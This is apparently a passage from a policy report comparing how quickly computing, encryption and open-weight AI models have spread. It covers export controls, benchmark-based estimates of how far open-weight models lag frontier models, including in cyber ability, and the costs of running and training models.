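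The best evidence that delay had value comes from the Cold War. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years over the Soviet Union. Mountain was judging his own programme, but Philip Hanson also thought the embargo had "probably" held back Soviet military capabilities. Lind and Mastanduno call Hanson's study of Soviet technology imports authoritative.

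Lind and Mastanduno are more doubtful about the controls. Soviet agents obtained much Western technology anyway, and a 1982 CIA report disclosed that weak enforcement had helped the Soviet military catch up in integrated circuits faster than expected. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet economy's inability to absorb and spread new technology probably did more than the controls to keep it behind. If they are right, the same controls would delay a country with capable companies of its own much less.

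By the 1990s it was also unclear how much a faster computer helped a weapons programme. Scientists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Export Administration told Congress that a computer's speed made little difference to weapons design below 7,000 MTOPS. Computing power did matter to countries that had already tested nuclear weapons, because simulations could replace some tests and help hide progress, but those countries also needed data from their own tests.

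Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) wrote in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* that a useful limit required an important military problem that needed the computing power, a hostile country able to work on that problem, and a machine that governments could control. They judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past", because few applications clearly met all three conditions.

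Clusters were an imperfect substitute for a supercomputer. Officials at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was easier to build than to run, because without a vendor's software its operators had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. A country that used clusters instead therefore needed some extra time and labour, even when they matched a supercomputer's rating.

The licensing system also let the government find and reverse some forbidden sales, because a large computer is a single object in a known place. In 1997 a Sun Microsystems computer that had gone to a Chinese military research institute without a licence was returned to the United States. Russia had installed 16 IBM computers at a nuclear weapons centre, and after two years of negotiation it moved them to a commercial computing centre.

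The limits probably delayed access by a few years during the Cold War, when only a handful of companies made such machines. By 2000 they did little more than cause inconvenience and provide some information about who was buying large systems. A more precise estimate isn't possible, because the government never made the assessment that GAO asked for.

### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Older methods required both sides to share a secret key in advance. In public-key encryption, each person publishes one key for locking messages and keeps another for unlocking them, so strangers can write to each other privately. American researchers published a practical method, RSA, in 1977. A mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency had found essentially the same method in 1973, but the agency kept it secret until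 1997.

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that brought public-key encryption to home computers. That was 14 years after the publication of RSA and 18 after the secret discovery. Other people put PGP on the internet, and it soon had users abroad.

American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. Federal authorities began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 over PGP's spread abroad and dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. The federal appeals court ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Ninth Circuit, 1999) mentions a declaration Zimmermann gave about the investigation in support of another programmer's case.

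The programmer, Daniel Bernstein, had devised an encryption method as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he needed one for both the academic paper and the program, though it later exempted the paper. Bernstein sued in February 1995, arguing that the licensing rules violated the constitutional right to free speech.

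The government defended the controls as a way to protect intelligence gathering. A State Department official told the court that the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers to hide their communications. The rules therefore counted putting a program on the internet as an export unless the publisher took precautions to keep it from going abroad, but they did not cover the same code printed on paper. In another case, the State Department classed a floppy disk as a defence article even though it held only code copied from a published book. PGP's supporters used this gap in 1997 by shipping the program's source code abroad as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned.

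In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read as well as for machines to run, so it can express ideas. The export rules let officials refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, set no firm deadline once a case went to the president, and allowed no appeal to a court. The majority held that the rules were therefore an unconstitutional restraint on publication.

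The ruling did not stand, though people often remember the case as the one that ended the controls. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling within months to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 a judge ended the case because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs for students, won a more lasting ruling. In April 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held unanimously that the First Amendment protects source code, according to the AAUP, an association of American professors that had supported Junger. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

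The government relaxed the rules without a final court judgment forcing it to, though the lawsuits surely added pressure, as did software companies that were losing foreign sales. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued in January, allowed exports of any encryption product to individuals, companies and other non-government users abroad. A second rule with the same title, issued in October, ended a 30-day waiting period for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

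### What the encryption rules bought

The government relaxed the rules almost nine years after PGP's release. In that time, the rules did very little to stop anyone determined to use strong encryption, because PGP was free and already abroad. The government could prosecute a publisher but had no way to recall the copies.

The rules had more effect on people who never thought about encryption. American companies that wanted to sell one product worldwide had to weaken its encryption or maintain a separate export version. In the mid-1990s the export version of the Netscape web browser used keys so short that a French student broke one in about eight days with borrowed computers. Most users kept whatever their software came with, so intelligence agencies may well have been able to read a good deal of traffic in the 1990s that stronger encryption would have hidden. Any record of what they learned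 is secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the delay produced useful intelligence, which is the best argument for it.

The harms are easier to see. Ordinary users abroad had weaker protection against criminals as well as against American intelligence, and some of the weakness outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the short export keys, and that an attacker could make some then-current browsers use them.

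The controls therefore delayed common use of strong encryption much more than they delayed use by the first capable users. This suited their stated purpose poorly, because the terrorists and foreign armies the government named had more reason than most people to find a copy of PGP.

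## How far behind the frontier are the AI models anyone can download?

The best open-weight models are roughly three to eight months behind the best closed models that the public can use. Most estimates from 2026 fall between four and seven months. The largest open-weight models need data-centre machines, so few hobbyists can run them at home. The latest estimate for models that fit on one gaming graphics card, from August 2025, is a lag of 6 to 12 months.

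Even the longest of these lags is short by historical standards. Gene cloning took about 13 years to reach students, and home computers took 18 to match the Cray-1.

### General ability

Testers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as exam questions or programming jobs. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on this index. To measure the lag, researchers take the best open-weight model's score and look up when a closed model first scored that high.

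In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models had lagged the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Individual lags varied even more. The Chinese company DeepSeek took about 14 months to match GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V2, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model for about seven weeks in the summer of 2024.

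Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, then averaged the results. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest general estimate, dated 3 December 2026. It uses a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

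Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, calculates a similar lag in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), putting open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. It uses data from the evaluation group METR, which estimates the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can do tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models can.

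### How CAISI measures ability

The longest general estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

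A simple average of the scores would depend heavily on how hard each benchmark happened to be. CAISI instead borrowed a method from educational testing, where examiners estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. In its version, the probability p that a model solves a task depends only on the model's ability θ minus the task's difficulty δ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

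This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and p is close to 0 for much harder tasks and close to 1 for much easier ones. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The odds are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on their abilities. CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds:

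odds of the stronger model / odds of the weaker model = 3^(difference in points / 200)

V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest closed model in the comparison, scored 1260. Each 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so the 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 12.5 times V4 Pro's odds (3^(460/200)). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are 12.5 to 1, a success rate of about 93%.

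| V4 Pro's success rate on a task | GPT-5.5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The same difference in ability therefore matters much less on easy tasks. For the same reason, a benchmark can't show much of a gap between two models that have both nearly mastered it.

CAISI converted points into months by comparing V4 Pro with earlier American models. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months before. In July 2026, CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before it, in December 2025.

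Measuring ability with one number has a drawback, because it assumes that a model that is better at one kind of task is better at all of them. GLM-5.2 doesn't fit that assumption well. CAISI found its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, so it was only four months behind in that field.

### Cyber ability

Governments test cyber ability separately because a model that can break into computers is dangerous even if it is mediocre at everything else. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published its first estimate of how far downloadable models lag behind the frontier in cyber ability. It put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 4-month and 7-month figures came from different kinds of test.

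The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test one skill, with difficulty ranging from technical non-expert to expert. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind.

The higher figure comes from cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to attack without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier. V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been a leading cyber model even when new.

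Kimi K3 followed in July. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested it before Moonshot published the weights, and found it well below the best closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On average, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 scored 32%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

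The two institutes did not convert these results into a gap in months. They called the results preliminary, and their score for Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower the scores. The comparison therefore shows what each model can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get it to do.

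By October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model in cyber ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI's separate cyber index puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

| Published | Measured by | Test | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index | Best available, 2023–2025 | 3 |
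| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index | Best available, January–May 2026 | 4 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
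| December 2026 | Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General index | Amazon Ergo | 6 |

### Why the benchmarks disagree

A developer can make a model look closer to the frontier by choosing which benchmarks to report. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI, which had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, found that the same model was eight months behind the frontier.

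CAISI's scores show where the difference comes from:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 78% |
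| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity puzzles) | 32% | 71% |

Both models score near the maximum on the mathematics competition, so it can no longer measure the gap between them. The questions for ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set and for PortBench are not public, and V4 Pro is more than 30 percentage points behind on both.

A developer can train a model, deliberately or not, on questions that resemble a public test or even on the test itself. The model's score then rises more than its general ability does. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found open-weight models roughly eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks, but only four to six months behind on public ones. Epoch AI cites the same pattern as a reason its four-month estimate may be too short.

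Private tests can exaggerate the lag, however. To keep the questions secret, a tester may avoid the Chinese developer's own service and run the model through another company, whose set-up may contain errors that lower the score. CAISI guarded against this by running V4 Pro on rented machines and checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond. Its estimate of an eight-month lag is therefore unlikely to be the result of a technical fault, but it applies to only one model, and GLM-5.2 did better two months later.

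Long tasks may also widen the gap, because one bad step can make an agent fail after hours of planning and acting. GLM-5.2 lagged by almost seven months on AISI's long attacks, compared with four on its short tasks. AISI regards the longer figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked cyber skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Mozilla's 4.4-month figure, also for long tasks, suggests that length alone doesn't add several months.

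Benchmarks also go out of date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that each benchmark belongs to a particular era of AI, so models from all periods shouldn't be compared on one fixed set. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, estimates that the focus of testing changes every 12 to 18 months. Lambert says leading American companies are moving from programming into work such as accounting, law and healthcare, which have little public training data and few good tests. Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle most in these areas, though there is little evidence so far. If Lambert is right, the published lags are too short for the newest kinds of work.

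Every estimate understates the gap by an unknown amount, because outsiders can't test unreleased models. An open-weight model that is four months behind the public frontier may be much further behind the best model inside a leading company.

### Why the calculations disagree

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag depends on a lenient rule for catching up. Epoch AI reruns its index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of those runs. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the same scores gave a lag of six months.

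The lenient rule avoids treating a tiny difference in score as a real one. But under this rule, uncertainty always shortens the measured lag, because a model with few test results has a wide range of plausible scores and is more easily counted as equal to another model.

Another method divides the gap in points by the speed at which the frontier is rising. Epoch AI estimated that speed at about 15 points a year since April 2024, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18:

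8 points ÷ 15 points a year ≈ 0.53 years, or 6.4 months

The ends of that interval give estimates of 5.3 and 7.4 months. That range includes the six months from the stricter matching rule, so the lenient rule probably accounts for most of the difference between four months and more than six.

The division works only if the frontier keeps rising at the same speed, but it seems to have sped up recently. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 by 11 November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the scale stayed the same, that is a rise of 15 points in less than seven months. At that speed, a gap of 8 points would be only about three and a half months. The lag can therefore get shorter while the difference in ability stays the same.

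The lag also depends on the day it is measured. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind on Raschka's measure. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared in those 29 days. The lag is lowest on the day a model is released, then grows by a day every day until a better one is released. Raschka's release-day figures for earlier models, such as 95 days for Kimi K3, are therefore lower than the average lag over the whole period.

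Moonshot also offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service in October, some weeks before it published the weights. Counting from October would shorten the lag, but nobody could download the model until November.

Allowing for all this, four months looks like the low end of a fair estimate of the lag in the first half of 2026. Six to eight months is more realistic for difficult tasks that developers haven't practised on. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have shortened the lag since then, but most of the evidence for that comes from one index.

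### Is the lag shrinking?

AISI's figures suggest that the lag on cyber tasks shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI's general figures rose slightly, from three months to four, but it changed its method and the period it covered, so the lag may not have grown. Raschka's release-day lags show no clear trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon Ergo.

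Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, showed in June how easily one benchmark can mislead. On the main index from Artificial Analysis, the lag between downloadable models and the frontier had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. But when Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 of the company's measures, the average lag had stayed at just under five months throughout.

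Raschka's measurement, which used a related index from the same company, happened to fall on the predicted day. The best open-weight model was still three months behind. Open-weight developers have kept pace with a fast-moving frontier for about two years, but the evidence doesn't show that they are about to catch up.

### The jump of April 2026

An average lag is weak evidence of how long a sudden advance takes to spread. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so risky that it gave access only to selected defenders of important software.

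Open-weight models had not matched that jump by July. GLM-5.2 was at the level of closed models from before April, and AISI warned that its estimate of 4 to 7 months did not predict how soon an open-weight model would repeat the advance. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the target program runs, which is the most serious outcome. The leading closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

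GLM-5.3 came much closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete, working attacks without human help. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview five months earlier because it had this ability. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open-weight models are dangerous.

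Independent results are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes an October test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag also puts GLM-5.3 at about the level of the best closed models from March or April. However, having the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview doesn't mean GLM-5.3 can use it as reliably.

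The clearest match is Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three new cyber ranges with stronger security than the older ones. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range. AISI treats Mythos 5 as representative of the closed frontier in June, two months after Mythos Preview, so Kimi K3.1 Pro has very probably passed Mythos Preview's April level too, at least on long simulated attacks.

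An open-weight model therefore matched the April jump by November 2026, about seven months later, and GLM-5.3 may have done so sooner. The lag behind Mythos 5 was about five months. Even an unusually large advance reached downloadable models within the range AISI had measured for ordinary progress, so that range is now a more credible guide to the next such advance.

### What fits on a home computer

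Someone who downloads a model's weights still needs a machine with enough memory to hold them. The minimum is simple to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers usually train models with about 16 bits for each weight. Hobbyists often reduce this to 4 bits, which loses some quality but cuts the memory needed to a quarter. At 4 bits, each weight takes half a byte, so a model with 32 billion weights needs 16 gigabytes (GB).

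The leading open-weight models are far too big to fit in a gaming card's memory. GLM-5.2 has roughly 744 billion weights. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory and cost just under $2,500 in August 2025.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits per weight | RTX 5090 cards to hold the weights |
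|---|---|---|---|
| A model for home use | 32 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | About 744 billion | 372 GB | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB (1.4 TB) | 44 |

At the 2025 price, the cards alone would cost almost $30,000 for GLM-5.2 and almost $110,000 for Kimi K3. No ordinary home computer has room for that many cards, or a power supply that could run them.

Memory has to hold a model's weights, information about the text it is working on, and its software. In August 2025 Epoch AI allowed about 7 GB for a text of about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and about 2 GB for the software. It also assumed slightly more than half a byte per weight, which is typical in practice. Those assumptions left room for about 40 billion weights on an RTX 5090 and about 27 billion on its predecessor, the RTX 4090.

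Longer texts leave less memory for a model's weights. Epoch AI noted that some reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, produced 20,000 tokens on average. That much text could take up about 16 GB, leaving room for only about 25 billion weights on the newer card. An agent that works for hours must keep even more text in memory, so long tasks are especially hard to run at home.

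Users can get around the limit by keeping part of a model in the computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but much slower, or by storing the weights with fewer than 4 bits each, which makes the answers worse. Epoch AI thought these techniques would shorten the home lag only modestly.

### The lag at home

Epoch AI compared the best models that can run on a single gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. It drew a trend line through each group's scores and measured how many months apart the lines were on average.

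| Measure | Average lag of models for one gaming card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning questions) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences between answers) | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024, when it was one of the most capable models in the world. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-weight model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% about seven months later, in July 2025. A hobbyist can run it on a good graphics card.

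The lag is longest on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. A developer can't prepare for users' questions as easily as for a fixed exam. Epoch AI warned that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, and that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. None of the four measures specifically tests long, independent work.

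Epoch AI's list of its open-weight research runs to the end of October 2026 and has no newer estimate for home hardware, but Epoch's general index offers a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion weights and so would fit on an RTX 5090, scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 when it came out ten months earlier, in April 2025. Ten months is within the range of 6 to 12 months, but Qwen's score has a wide 90% interval, from 141 to 151, and is for the version Alibaba runs on its own machines. A 4-bit copy at home might do slightly worse.

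If the home lag also applied to cyber ability, a model on a gaming card would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. This is only a guess, because Epoch AI measured the lag mainly on exam questions and chat. The open-weight models that came close to Mythos Preview in 2026 are also much too large for one card, and nobody has shown how much of their cyber ability a model with 40 billion weights can retain.

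### Renting a machine

Hobbyists don't have to own the hardware. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing a model's weights lets other organisations host it on their own machines. Any company with enough processors can then sell access to it. Developers can't always meet demand themselves. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it introduced Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Hosting is already a large business. Cloutier and colleagues report that one hosting company, Fireworks, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's programming interface handled at the end of March.

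The price is well within a hobbyist's means. AISI calculated that one long attempt at a cyber range, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. For someone who can pay by card, the lag is therefore close to the four to seven months for downloadable models, rather than the longer lag for home hardware.

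A company that rents out access to a downloadable model has some control over its use, much as the developer of a closed model does. But if one host turns a customer away, the customer can try another, possibly in a different country, or rent bare processors and load the weights directly, as CAISI did to test V4 Pro.

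## Why does AI spread faster than biotechnology and computing did?

AI spreads faster mainly because a trained model is a file. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them without repeating the training. Computer makers had to build a new machine for each owner, and biologists had to teach each newcomer a skill.

| | Recombinant DNA | Computing | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
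| Starting event | First gene cloning, 1973 | ENIAC, 1945, or the first commercial microprocessor, 1971 | Release of the best closed model of the day |
| Amateur milestone | Students clone genes in class, 1986–88; amateurs organise, 2008 | The Altair 8800 kit, 1975 | An equally good model that anyone can download, or one that fits on a gaming card |
| Lag | 13–15 years to students, 35 to organised amateurs | 29 years from ENIAC, 3 from the microprocessor | Mostly 4–7 months to download, 6–12 months on a gaming card |
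| What had to become cheap | Laboratory supplies and equipment | Processors and memory | Training a model that matches the leader's, and running it |
| What could not be copied | Practical skill | The machine itself | The processors that run the model, and the means to train the next one |

Each AI lag starts when a better closed model appears, while the biotechnology and computing lags start with an invention. The closest match in computing is the Cray-1 supercomputer, whose performance took 18 years to reach home computers. Even on that comparison, AI spreads at least 18 times faster.

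Timing explains part of the difference. The microprocessor and CRISPR each reached amateurs within about four years, because most of what amateurs needed already existed. Language models became useful later still, when many people already owned graphics cards bought for games and the internet could deliver very large files. Their lag of 6 to 12 months is much less surprising compared with three or four years than with 35 years.

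### Copying a file, a machine and a skill

A 16-gigabyte model that fits on a gaming graphics card downloads in about 21 minutes on a home connection of 100 megabits per second. GLM-5.2, at 372 gigabytes, takes a little over eight hours. Every copy works as well as the original, and later copies cost no more to make than earlier ones.

Early personal computer software could be copied too, but a copied tape of Altair BASIC was useless without an Altair, and every Altair needed its own chips. Model weights also need a machine to run on, so hardware still slows the spread of the largest models, though renting it avoids much of the delay.

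Biological material is easy to copy. Bacteria copy a cloned gene each time they divide, and a gene's sequence is text that one person can email to another. But each new person has to learn through practice how to keep the cells alive, notice contamination, and work out why an experiment failed. The number of people who had manipulated DNA took decades to reach the hundreds of thousands, whereas a popular file could reach that many people within days.

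### The same result for less computing

Once somebody has published a model, it spreads by copying, and falling training costs mean that developers other than the leader can afford to make one. Pilz and colleagues split the fall in cost into two trends. The computation that a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy on ImageNet, the photograph-sorting test, about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

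If the two trends multiply, the cost after t months is:

cost = starting cost × 2^(−t/24) × 2^(−t/9)

Together they halve the cost about every six and a half months, which implies a 161-fold fall over four years. The cost of the ImageNet classifier fell by close to that amount between 2017 and 2021, but this is a weak test because the nine-month figure comes from the same benchmark. GPT-3, a language model, provides a better test. Two years after it appeared, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, while the six-and-a-half-month rate predicts about a thirteenth.

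GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, can illustrate the argument Pilz and colleagues base on these trends.

| Budget for training | Fall in cost needed to match GPT-4 | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | None | None |
| $1 million (a small company) | 100-fold | 3.6 years |
| $1,000 (a hobbyist) | 100,000-fold | 9.1 years |

These waits illustrate the access effect, and the performance effect occurs at the same time. After those nine years, the large investor's $100 million would buy as much training as $10 trillion would have bought in 2023. Large investors also keep raising their budgets. If this one doubled its spending every two years, the rate Pilz and colleagues report, it would be spending about $2.3 billion by the time the hobbyist matched GPT-4. Its budget would then be 2.3 million times the hobbyist's, up from 100,000 times at the start.

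On this argument, the same cause widens access and increases the biggest spenders' lead. Pilz and colleagues expect those spenders to reach most new capabilities first, but they note that specialised models are an exception. An early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation as GPT-3. A small organisation could therefore be the first to reach some narrow capabilities.

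### What later data show

Efficiency has kept improving, possibly faster than the example assumes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many benchmarks on one scale and estimated how quickly algorithms had improved. Its estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. If the cost of matching GPT-4 fell tenfold each year, the hobbyist would wait five years instead of nine.

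Spending by leading AI developers has grown much faster than Pilz and colleagues assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which is about 90 times the 2023 rate. These figures include the computing used to serve customers, so the company's training budget may have grown more slowly.

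The large investors have kept their lead as a group, but no one company has held first place for long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 held first place on Epoch AI's general index for about a year. After another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks. Companies with similar budgets evidently match each other's advances quickly.

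For hobbyists, published weights have mattered more than cheaper training. In June 2024 Google published Gemma 2, whose 27 billion weights fit on one gaming graphics card. In Epoch AI's data, it scored 36% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 31% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. It also rated slightly higher when users compared answers. Hobbyists therefore waited about one year for a model of that quality. Most of the difference between one year and nine is due to a large company giving away a model it had paid to train.

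Efficiency helped here too, because it reduces the cost of running a model as well as of training it. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion weights, 67 times as many as Gemma 2. Without that reduction, the weights would have been free but too large to run on a home computer. People who rent access have benefited as well. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the fall varied widely between tasks.

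The best open-weight models have meanwhile grown larger. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model with more weights than GPT-4, according to a commentator's blog post, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The newest downloadable models need more expensive machines, even though any fixed level of ability can run on cheaper machines each year.

### Learning from the leaders

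Developers with less money can also save on research by learning what the leaders did. For years they could read about it in the leaders' own publications. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training data in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that new methods increasingly spread through leaks, employees who change jobs, and other researchers making the same discovery.

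Those routes can still be quick. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months, some using several times less computation. Knowing that something is possible makes it easier to justify the effort of reproducing it.

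Ho asked whether such shortcuts could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power. A gap that large is realistic, because in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

Ho doubted that smaller developers could invent better methods faster. Testing a new method takes a lot of computation, some methods bring larger gains to larger models, and the leaders can pay more for talented staff. Copying methods does not close the gap either, because the leaders can also copy from their followers, especially when those followers publish their models. Even a developer that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the rival kept improving.

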